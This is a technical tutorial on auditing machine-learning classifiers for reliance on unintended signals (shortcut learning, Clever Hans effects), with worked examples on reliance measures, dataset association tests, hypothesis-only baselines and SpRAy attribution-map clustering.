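# Detecting a Model's Reliance on Unintended Signals Before Deployment

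## Unintended signals and why test accuracy does not show them

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out its answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% when nobody present did. Questioners unintentionally jerked their heads slightly upward once the taps reached the right number, and the horse stopped when it saw this movement.

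A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of several classes. Its designers fit it to labeled examples, and the fitting process will use any property of the input that helps to predict the label. An *unintended signal* is a property that predicts the label in the training data but that the designers did not mean the model to use.

The literature has many names for reliance on unintended signals. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name of the horse Clever Hans to image classifiers, one of which recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped a range of failures under the term "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision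 rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, and they list older terms for the problem, including dataset bias and learning under covariate shift. The vocabulary is still split. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that researchers mostly cite work from their own community. "Spurious feature", "confounder" and "Clever Hans cue" all mean roughly what "unintended signal" means here.

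### Association and reliance

An *association* is a statistical link between a signal and the label in a dataset. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) writes the condition as P(label | signal) ≠ P(label). Its example is the word "never" in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, where each label records whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears. This association is a property of the dataset and does not show whether a particular model trained on MNLI uses the word.

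A model *relies* on a signal if its output changes when the signal changes and everything else stays fixed. Pfungst ran this test on the horse, Hans, by changing his own posture and keeping the sum the same. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave similar results.

Two models trained on the same data, and so exposed to the same associations, can still differ in which signals they rely on. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI and edited candidate signals out of the text. They confirmed that BERT relied on 9 of 10 signals and RoBERTa on 6.

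So an auditor has at least two separate questions: does the signal predict the label in the data, and does the model's output depend on it? People often mix in a third, which is whether the signal can be read from the model's internal states, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The usual test is to train a small second classifier, called a probe, on those numbers. A successful probe does not prove that the model relies on the signal, as a small example shows.

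### A classifier that looks only at the tag

A training set might contain 500 photographs of horses and 500 of other things, with a photographer's tag on 95% of the horse pictures and 5% of the others. These images form four *groups*, or sets of examples that share both a label and a value of the signal: 475 tagged horses, 25 untagged horses, 25 tagged non-horses and 475 untagged non-horses. The tag is very strongly associated with horses, which appear in 95% of the tagged images but only 50% of all images.

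One imaginary classifier outputs "horse" whenever it finds a tag and ignores the rest of the image. Another uses only the shape of the animal and is right on 95% of images in every group.

| Test images | Tag-only classifier | Shape-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set with the same tag pattern as training | 95% | 95% |
| Tags assigned at random | 50% | 95% |
| Only untagged horses and tagged non-horses | 0% | 95% |

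The scores are identical on the ordinary held-out set. The tag-only classifier misclassifies every untagged horse and every tagged non-horse, but these make up 5% of the set, so the errors lower its accuracy by only five points. Its accuracy on the group where it does worst, called worst-group accuracy, is zero. When the tags are random, they carry no information about the label, and the tag-only classifier scores 50% if the classes are the same size, whatever share of images has a tag.

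A probe can detect the tag even in a classifier that does not use it. Suppose the shape-only classifier is a network with two internal units, one that responds to tags and one that responds to horse shapes, and its final layer gives the tag unit a weight of zero. A probe would recover the tag perfectly, yet adding or removing a tag would never change the output. A probe's result could mislead even if the network had no tag unit. Because horses in this dataset usually come with tags, a probe that predicted a tag whenever the shape unit indicated a horse would be right 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

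The same arithmetic applies to the output. The shape-only classifier ignores the tag, yet it outputs "horse" on 90.5% of tagged images and 9.5% of untagged ones. An auditor who saw this 81-point gap might well conclude that the classifier uses the tag. To find out whether it does, the auditor would have to change the tag and hold the rest of the picture fixed.

### Why a held-out set cannot tell the rules apart

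Developers usually evaluate a model by splitting the available data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution. The test can therefore detect overfitting, where a model fits its training examples but fails on new ones of the same kind. It does not detect reliance on an unintended signal, because the signal is associated with the correct answer in the test set too.

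Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In their training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve both the training set and a test set with the same layout: classify by shape, classify by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The small fully connected network they trained used location. It did very well on new images with the old layout but fell to chance when they moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the right answer, so the network had no way to infer it. Architecture matters too. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it could not have used location in this way.

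The toy example's problem also occurs in real datasets. Delzer and Bender note that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high through model selection and overstates how well the model will generalise. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that worked on scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. It could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital's identity, with little information about the lungs. A bigger test set from the original hospitals would only have given a more precise estimate of the same misleading score.

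### Two measures of reliance

The *spurious score* comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Take the inputs that lack the signal and that the model assigns to some class other than the one the signal goes with. Add the signal to each, and count the share that switches to the signal's class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + s) = c \;\big|\; x \text{ lacks } s,\; f(x) \neq c\big)$$

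Here f(x) is the class that the model outputs, s is the signal and c is the class it goes with. In the example, the tag-only classifier puts all 500 untagged images in the class "other". When a tag is added to each image, it puts all 500 in "horse", so its score is 1. The shape-only classifier scores 0. In their experiments, Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as free of reliance if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested. These cut-offs served to produce two clearly different sets of models, not to set limits of acceptable risk. A model that scores 0.4 could still do a lot of damage.

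The *paired shift* works with probabilities instead of classes. Ravuru and Srivastava take inputs that contain the signal, make a copy of each without it, and average the change in the probability that the model gives to the signal's class:

$$\text{paired shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,p(c \mid x_i^{\text{without}}) - p(c \mid x_i)\,\big]$$

A negative value means that removing the signal lowers the probability, as expected if the model relies on it. If the tag-only classifier outputs probability 1 for "horse" with a tag and 0 without, the shift over the 500 tagged images is −1. If it outputs the frequencies in the training data, 0.95 and 0.05, the shift is −0.90, but the spurious score is still 1. The shift for the shape-only classifier is 0.

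The two measures can disagree by more than that. A classifier might work mainly by shape but add 0.10 to the probability of "horse" when it finds a tag, without this ever changing its prediction. Its spurious score would be 0 and its paired shift −0.10. The classifier still relies on the tag, and this could change its predictions on harder images where the shape is less clear. An auditor with access to probabilities should probably compute both measures.

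### How reliance turns into error after release

Neither measure gives the damage, which also depends on what the model will meet in use. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, derive a formula that connects the two. They split the input z into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the target y that the core part lacks. After release it carries none. Write h(z) for the model's prediction, and h̄ for that prediction averaged over the spurious part with the core part held fixed. Then

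$$E\big[(h(z)-y)^2\big] = E\big[(\bar h(z_{\text{core}})-y)^2\big] + E\big[(h(z)-\bar h(z_{\text{core}}))^2\big]$$

The left side is the error after release, and the right side is the error of the averaged predictor plus the variation in the output that the signal causes. Expanding the square on the left gives the two terms on the right and a cross term, 2E[(h − h̄)(h̄ − y)]. For any fixed core part, h − h̄ averages to zero by construction and is independent of y, so the cross term is zero and the equality holds.

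The formula holds only under three conditions. The error must be squared error. Every average, including the one inside h̄, must be over the data the model receives after release. And in those data, once the core part is known, the signal must provide no further information about the target.

The tag example satisfies all of these conditions when tags are random after release. Suppose horses are coded as 1 and other images as 0, the two classes are equally common, and half the images carry a tag. The tag-only classifier outputs 1 or 0 depending on the tag, so h̄ is 0.5 for every image. The averaged predictor has a squared error of 0.25, and the variation adds another 0.25. The total of 0.5 matches the classifier's 50% accuracy. Removing the reliance on the tag would halve the squared error, but the resulting predictor would output 0.5 for every image.

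If tags disappear altogether after release, the classifier always outputs 0 and misses every horse because it relied on the tag. Yet the variation term is zero, and the other term accounts for the whole error of 0.5. So a small variation term is not evidence of safety when it is measured on data where the signal never varies.

Tanaka and colleagues tested the idea on a model that predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. The algorithms use only the order of the values they are trying to minimise, so stretching those values without changing their order does not affect how the algorithms behave. But the stretching changed 23 of the 59 features the model received. The model reached an R² of 0.85 on the original test problems (1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average). On the stretched problems it reached 0.23, although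 the correct answers were identical on all 240 of them. A model restricted to the 36 unaffected features scored 0.45 on both. The evidence covers only one pair of algorithms and 24 benchmark functions. When the researchers also allowed for the choice of functions, the drop from 0.85 remained, but the comparison with 0.45 became inconclusive.

### When a correlated signal does no harm

If the link between signal and label persists after release, the last condition of the formula fails and the conclusion can reverse. Suppose the tags keep their 95% pattern and the only other evidence is a blurred outline that indicates the right class in 80% of images, with errors unrelated to the tag. The tag-only classifier has an error of 0.05. Averaging its output over the tag raises the error to about 0.16, so the model is worse without the tag.

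The experiments on algorithm selection show the same tradeoff. Features computed from ranks alone were far more stable than the full set, with an R² of 0.66 on both original and stretched problems, but on the original problems their R² was 0.19 lower than the full set's. If future problems were known to resemble the old ones, there would be reason to keep the full set. Geirhos and colleagues similarly concede that image classifiers can often identify an object from its surface texture instead of its shape. Relying on texture becomes a problem when a picture shows a cat with an elephant's skin.

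No test on existing data can establish that the link will persist, and for something like a photographer's tag or a hospital's token, that seems unlikely. Even a signal that continues to predict the historical label well may be one that no designer should accept. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon, trained on past decisions, that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges.

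### Why designers cannot list every unintended signal in advance

For most tasks worth giving to machine learning, it is impossible to write down the intended rule and count everything else as unintended. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and, for complex problems, mostly impossible to formalise, which is why designers use examples instead. Adebayo and colleagues call a signal spurious when it has no meaningful connection to the process that generates the data, such as a hospital tag on a hand X-ray when the task is to estimate the patient's age. They add that only someone with domain expertise can decide whether a signal is spurious.

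Experts also cannot identify every unintended signal. If designers want a medical model to outperform doctors, a pattern that no doctor uses could be a scanner artefact or a new medical finding. Some predictive patterns in images are nearly invisible to people. People can perceive other signals but do not think of them. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. A list of suspected signals drawn up beforehand is useful, but it will omit any that nobody thought of.

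### How an audit can fail

An audit can miss a signal that the model uses. Early tests of the horse Clever Hans had the same problem because the first blinders were too small. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had looked around them. The horse was right in 72% of those doubtful trials and in 24% of the 25 trials where it certainly could not see the questioner. The horse's owner pooled the two groups, which made about half the answers right and suggested that the horse could manage without seeing anyone. With larger blinders, the horse was right 6% of the time when it could not see the questioner and 89% when it could. Lapuschkin and colleagues similarly inspected by hand the maps of which pixels mattered to a neural network, for all 20 classes in the dataset, without noticing that the network partly identified aeroplanes by the padding at the edge of the image.

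The opposite failure is a false alarm, a report that the model relies on a signal it does not use. The 81-point gap in the horse example would lead to one. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps, which score each part of an input by its supposed contribution to the output, can also point to a signal in models that do not depend on it. A false alarm can keep a sound model from being deployed, or lead to an attempted repair that removes useful information.

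Investigators can also find a real problem but describe it wrongly. The horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed that Hans could hear questions he put silently in his mind. He tested this by blocking the sound, and 95% of the answers in 20 trials were wrong; in 28 trials with the sound unblocked, none were. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers even when he had not put the question in his mind. Hans did depend on the questioner, but through sight, so ear-muffs would not have fixed the problem. Similarly, if evaluators report that a classifier reads the text of a tag when it actually responds to the pale strip behind the letters, developers may erase the letters, leave the strip, and release a model that still relies on it.

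## Listing candidate signals before looking at the model

A model learns unintended signals from its training data, so an auditor can start by examining the data. The aim at this stage is to list candidate signals, each with some evidence that it correlates with the label.

### The history of the dataset

For each class, the auditor should find out who collected the examples, when, where and with what device, how software processed them afterwards, and what the annotators could see when they chose a label. Any answer that differs between classes points to a candidate signal. If one hospital supplied most of the pneumonia scans, the list should include whatever distinguishes that hospital's scans, such as metal tokens, scanner contrast or file compression.

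Instructions to annotators can also introduce unintended signals. In natural language inference, the task behind MNLI, the first sentence of a pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis, and the labels are entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction and neutral. For SNLI, an older dataset for this task, crowd workers read a photo caption from Flickr and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced some of the patterns in these hypotheses to the guidelines. The guidelines included an example caption about two dogs running through a field, with an entailed hypothesis that mentioned "animals outdoors" and a neutral one that had puppies running "to catch a stick". In the finished dataset, "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most characteristic of entailment,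 and clauses of purpose are a sign of neutral hypotheses.

Workers also seem to have found quick ways to write contradictions, such as saying that the person in the photo was sleeping, or mentioning a cat, since many of the captions were about dogs. "Sleeping" and "cat" became strong signs of contradiction. Someone who had read only the guidelines and a few dozen captions could have listed several of these signals in advance.

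### Predicting the source from the input

A difference in source can mislead a model only if the input contains some trace of it. The auditor can check for such a trace by training a simple classifier to predict the source from the input. Torralba and Efros introduced this test for image datasets in 2011 as "Name That Dataset". Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated it with three very large collections of web images. Their network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they split a single collection at random into pretend sources. The network could then succeed only by memorising individual images, which soon became intractable as they added more images.

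Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found it odd that a network with only 7,000 parameters had reached 72.4% on this task when twenty human experts had averaged 45.4%. The cause appeared to be the images' original resolution, which differs between the collections and leaves slight traces after every image is resized to a common size. Classifiers could tell the datasets apart even on computer-generated images with no meaningful content.

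Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the real images by content, using features from DINOv2, a network trained to give the same output for different crops and sizes of an image. The groups matched the datasets little better than chance, so they concluded that earlier work had greatly overstated the differences in content. This should not reassure an auditor much, because a classifier that receives pixels can use a resizing trace just as well as it can use content. Clustering also shows only the main divisions in a set of features, and can miss a smaller difference that a trained classifier would find. Liu and He reached about 78% accuracy with a linear classifier on the frozen features of another network that had been trained without the dataset names.

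The problem extends beyond web photographs to brain MRI scans. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite a study that identified the scans' source dataset with 71.5% accuracy.

Such a trace helps a model only if the source correlates with the label. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 80% of the scans are positive at one and 20% at the other. A model identifies the hospital correctly 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the diagnosis, and then guesses the more common diagnosis at the hospital it identified. It will be right on 74% of scans (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If half the scans at each hospital were positive, guessing from the hospital would be right on only 50%.

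It's best to train the source classifier on one class at a time. If the disease is more common at one hospital, a classifier trained on all classes together might identify that hospital by signs of the disease, and the auditor would mistake a legitimate medical feature for a trace of the scanner.

### Training on part of the input

Designers can sometimes identify a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the answer. In natural language inference, this part is the hypothesis, because the label is supposed to describe how the hypothesis relates to the premise. If a model trained only on hypotheses does better than always choosing the most common label, the hypotheses must contain something associated with the label.

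Gururangan and colleagues did this with fastText, a simple classifier that works from words and pairs of adjacent words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where the most common label makes up 34.3% of the test set. On the two test sets of MNLI it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network in the same way on ten datasets:

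| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI (development set) | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
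| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The four failures were on the four smallest datasets, so they may reflect a shortage of training data rather than the absence of a signal. In DPR, for example, the hypotheses repeat the premise with a pronoun replaced by a noun, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", and anyone who knows about dogs can reject that without the premise. Poliak and colleagues expected this design to favour a hypothesis-only model. Theirs scored no better than chance, but a stronger model might well have succeeded.

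A high score also needs interpretation. On SPR, the hypothesis-only network beat the best published result for models given both sentences, which was 80.6%. It correctly accepted the claim that experts were sentient and rejected the claim that a campaign was. Whether such knowledge about the world counts as an unintended signal depends on what the designers wanted. On FN+, the signal was probably grammar. An automatic procedure had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and the bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of 50 hypotheses the model had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

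*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the data. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that sentences from different models contain similar cues.

The same idea works for images. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a test by Model and Shamir, who cut a small, apparently blank patch of background from each picture in several object-recognition datasets and trained classifiers on the patches. Because the patches contain no part of the object, accuracy above chance means that lighting, camera noise or some other property of the setting correlates with the class.

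### Testing one candidate against the label

These baselines show that a signal exists, but not which signal it is. To identify it, the auditor needs specific candidates, written as yes-or-no questions that a program can answer for every example, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never" or has at least 12 words. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model write the questions. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, compared with a third of all hypotheses, so length should be one of the candidates.

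The simplest test of association starts from a two-by-two table. Suppose an auditor checks 20 photographs for the tag from the earlier horse example:

| | Horse | Not a horse |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 8 | 2 |
| No tag | 2 | 8 |

Among tagged images, the odds of a horse are 8 to 2, or 4. Among untagged images, they are 2 to 8, or 0.25. The *odds ratio* is the first divided by the second, which is 16. A ratio of 1 would mean no association between the tag and horses.

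With only 20 images, a lopsided table could arise by chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if tags and horses were unrelated. The test keeps the totals fixed and assumes the ten tags were assigned at random. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten images get tags. Exactly eight tags fall on horse images in 45 × 45 = 2,025 of them, nine do in 10 × 10 = 100, and all ten do in one. The probability of eight or more is 2,126/184,756, or about 0.012. Including the equally lopsided tables in the other direction doubles this and gives a p-value of 0.023.

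The calculation assumes that the examples are independent. Ten scans of the same patient are not independent, so an auditor who counts them as ten examples will get a p-value that is far too small.

The p-value has to be read together with the odds ratio, because in a dataset of several hundred thousand examples, an odds ratio barely above 1 can have a tiny p-value. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore set a significance threshold, a minimum odds ratio, and a minimum number of examples containing the feature.

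### Testing thousands of candidates

A p-value of 0.023 is weak evidence if the auditor tested a thousand candidates to find it. SNLI has a vocabulary of about 28,000 words. If none of them had any real link to a label, testing each one at a threshold of 0.01 would still produce up to about 280 chance findings. These would fill much of the list, and each would take time to investigate.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) applied it to SNLI, which lowered the threshold from 0.01 to about 0.00000036. The correction makes even one chance finding unlikely, but it misses weaker associations.

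The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni because it limits the share of findings that are false. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of k × 0.05/m. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and keeps that candidate and all those before it. For example, if five candidates have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.023, 0.041 and 0.60, their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is within its limit and the fourth and fifth are not, so the auditor keeps the first three candidates. With Bonferroni the auditor would keep two, and with no correction, four. If the tests are independent, the average share of false findings under Benjamini-Hochberg is at most 5%.

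The lenient procedure seems better for an audit. Listing a signal the model doesn't rely on adds one more test later, while a signal dropped from the list may never be tested.

Ravuru and Srivastava combine this procedure with a held-out replication. They divide the examples in two, search one part, and use the other to retest the candidates that passed. Even without the correction, only about three of 280 chance findings would pass again at 0.01. The second part also gives a less biased estimate of the odds ratio, since candidates that stood out in the search probably did so partly by luck.

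Replicating a result on the second part of the dataset protects only against chance findings. Like any held-out set, that part shares the dataset's own patterns, so a hospital's token would pass the test both times.

### Is every correlated word suspect?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews, which usually comes with praise. Negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning, and a competent reader would never judge a review by that word alone. They use the term "competency problem" for a task in which no single feature gives information about the label.

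They then show why real datasets depart from this ideal. Suppose a word goes equally often with two labels in unbiased data. Whenever an annotator thinks of an example that pairs the word with the less natural label, they discard it with probability r and think of another. Among examples with the word, the share that have the other label becomes

$$P(y = 1 \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

This share is one half when r = 0 and two thirds when r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not bring the share back to one half. At a threshold of five standard errors, roughly what the Bonferroni correction requires here, a word with r = 0.5 becomes detectable at about 225 occurrences. A word with r = 0.1 has a share of 52.6% and becomes detectable at about 9,000 occurrences.

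When Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a very large number of words exceeded the threshold, including common ones with slight biases, such as "for" and "to" for the neutral label. Earlier work had overlooked these words because it ranked words by the strength of the association. The slight biases may still affect models. Gardner and colleagues also gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. The model assigned 8 to 15 percentage points more probability to a label when the input was one of the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to that label than when it was one of the 50 with the weakest. They acknowledge that single-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats words in context.

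Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that whether a word correlates with the label doesn't show whether the label depends on it. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but changing the dish in a given sentence would not change its sentiment. The label can also depend on words that don't correlate with it. Suppose reviewers are as likely to write "wasn't disappointing" as "was great", and "wasn't great" as "was disappointing". Then neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it. Since nearly every word in a real dataset correlates with some label, he concludes that identifying the correlations that pose a real threat requires knowledge of the task.

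Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw a related distinction between irrelevant and necessary features. A director's name in a review is irrelevant because changing it almost never changes the correct label, while the word "not" is often necessary because removing it often changes the label. A good model should ignore the name but use "not", and using "not" is a mistake only if the model predicts the label from that word alone. It helps to record next to each candidate signal whether changing it would change the correct label. Without that note, an auditor could later raise a false alarm about a model that handles negation correctly.

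Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, make a different objection to the argument. If single words are suspect because context can reverse them, then so are pairs of words. Their example training set has four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so testing single words would reveal no correlation with the label. A model could still memorise the pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Extending the rule to all combinations of words would leave a model nothing to learn from. They also think models need default assumptions for when context is missing, such as that people are happy to receive a gift.

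The dispute is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a model can sensibly use "amazing" to classify reviews, but they object to treating this as evidence that it understands language. Most people auditing a product care about how well it does its task. For them, the statistical test is a good way to find candidate signals, but Eisenstein is right that it cannot determine which ones matter.

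### A case from network traffic

Encrypted network traffic is a useful third case because people have much weaker intuitions about it than about pictures or sentences. Classifiers in this field identify the application behind a connection, or detect malware, without being able to read the content. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, examined 19 public datasets with a tool called BiasSeeker. It extracts every field from the raw packets, such as addresses, port numbers and timestamps, and ranks the fields by their association with the label.

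Many fields take thousands of values, so a two-by-two table would not do. Wang and colleagues use adjusted mutual information. Mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how much knowing a field X reduces uncertainty about the label Y. On its own it is misleading, because a field with a different value in every packet identifies each packet, and so its label, perfectly. The adjustment subtracts the value expected when the labels are shuffled:

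$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(X;Y) - E[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - E[I(X;Y)]}$$

Here H is entropy, the total uncertainty in a variable. A field with a different value for every example would predict shuffled labels as perfectly as the real ones, so its adjusted score is zero.

A person then uses domain knowledge to sort the top-ranked fields. Addresses, ports and server names can reveal the label directly, and dataset makers often used them to assign it. Timestamps and sequence numbers start from a value specific to the session, so packets from one session share their leading digits. Wang and colleagues replaced these numbers with the differences between packets and found that the association with the label fell most in the malware datasets.

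The remaining fields, such as the TCP window size (how much data a machine is ready to receive), mostly reflect network conditions. Wang and colleagues checked window size by comparing recordings of the same applications on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. The distribution of window sizes differed far more between the two networks (a divergence of 2.36) than the distribution of packet lengths did (0.06). A classifier that used window size could therefore fail just because a customer had a poor connection.

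Suspicion alone doesn't justify deleting a field. The server name may be a fair clue to which application is running, but malware authors can change it. Wang and colleagues present the ranking as a way to narrow hundreds of fields to a manageable number, and they leave the final decision to a person.

### What the list leaves out

Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that any field a model exploits must have some association with the label and should therefore appear near the top of their ranking. A field with a weak association can rank low and still affect a model. Features can also determine the label together when each has no association with it alone, as the four phrases of Schwartz and Stanovsky show. Testing pairs of words would help, but 28,000 words form about 392 million pairs.

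A list also contains only signals that a person thought to test or a program was built to test. Liu and He checked for superficial traces in their images by distorting colours and adding noise, and accuracy remained high, but according to Saleknia and Sabokrou, they had not considered resolution. BiasSeeker scores packets one at a time, so it would not score a revealing timing pattern across several packets.

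A model may not use a candidate signal even if the signal has a strong association with the label. When Wang and colleagues set the sequence and acknowledgement numbers to zero in SurfsharkVPN, a VPN dataset, the accuracy of NetMamba, a large pre-trained classifier, fell from 96.2% to 85.7%, while that of a decision tree fell from 96.6% to 95.2%. Both models had the same traffic, and so the same associations, to learn from.

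## Clustering attribution maps to find unknown signals

To find signals missing from the list, an auditor can examine how the trained model arrives at its outputs. If a horse classifier uses a photographer's tag, an attribution map for a tagged photograph should give high scores to the tag's pixels. But a large dataset yields far more maps than anyone can study closely, and someone reviewing them one at a time may miss a pattern that appears in only a few.

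Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) for this problem. It computes an attribution map for every image in a class and groups similar maps together, so a person only has to inspect a handful of groups.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The maps usually come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the score that a network gives to a class and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel holds a share, called its relevance. The shares must add up to the score:

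$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

R_p is the relevance of pixel p, and f(x) is now the numerical score for the class instead of the class itself. To keep the total constant, each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

Here a_i is the output of unit i, and w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j in the layer above.

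Consider a network with two inputs, one for a tag and one for the shape of a horse, both equal to 1. Hidden unit A computes 3 × tag + 1 × shape, which is 4. Hidden unit B computes 2 × shape − 1 × tag, which is 1. The score for "horse" is A + 2B, or 6. A contributes 4 to this score and B contributes 2, so A's relevance is 4 and B's is 2. A passes back 3 to the tag and 1 to the shape. B receives 2 from the shape and −1 from the tag, which sum to 1, so it passes back 2 × 2/1 = 4 to the shape and 2 × (−1)/1 = −2 to the tag.

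A common variant of the rule counts only positive contributions. B then passes all of its relevance to the shape:

| | From A | From B | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, basic rule | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Shape, basic rule | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Tag, positive contributions only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Shape, positive contributions only | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both versions add up to 6, but the tag gets a sixth of the relevance under one and half under the other. Setting the tag to 0 lowers the score from 6 to 5, and this drop of 1 matches the relevance the basic rule gives the tag. The match depends on the network having no constant terms and on neither hidden unit switching off, conditions that real networks rarely meet. Conservation alone therefore doesn't make a relevance score a measure of reliance.

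The basic rule can also become numerically unstable when the inputs to a unit nearly cancel. Partly for this reason, Lapuschkin and colleagues used several variants. One adds a small number to the denominator, and another weights positive and negative contributions separately.

### SpRAy step by step

1. Choose one class and compute an attribution map for every image in it.
2. Shrink the maps to a common grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 × 20 cells.
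3. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is roughly the logarithm of the number of maps. Record the links in a table W, with W_ij = 1 if either map is among the other's nearest neighbours and 0 if neither is.
4. Form the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, where D lists the number of links each map has.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of L, sort them from smallest to largest, and look for a sudden jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the suggested number of clusters.
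6. Assign the maps to clusters and plot them in two dimensions. The usual tool is t-SNE, which tries to place similar items close together.
7. Have a person look at images and maps from each cluster and decide what the model is using.

The eigenvalues in step 5 work as a count because of a property of L. Give each map i a number v_i. Then

$$v^\top L\, v = \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} (v_i - v_j)^2$$

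If the maps fall into two groups with no links between them, assigning 1 to every map in the first group and 0 to every map in the second makes every term in the sum zero. Each separate group adds one eigenvalue of zero.

Suppose three maps have their relevance on the tag and three have it on the horse, and each map links only to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the jump after the second indicates two clusters. Real groups are seldom this separate. If one link is added between a tag map and a horse map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The second is still much closer to zero than to 3, so the auditor would again count two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised form of L, which changes the values but allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

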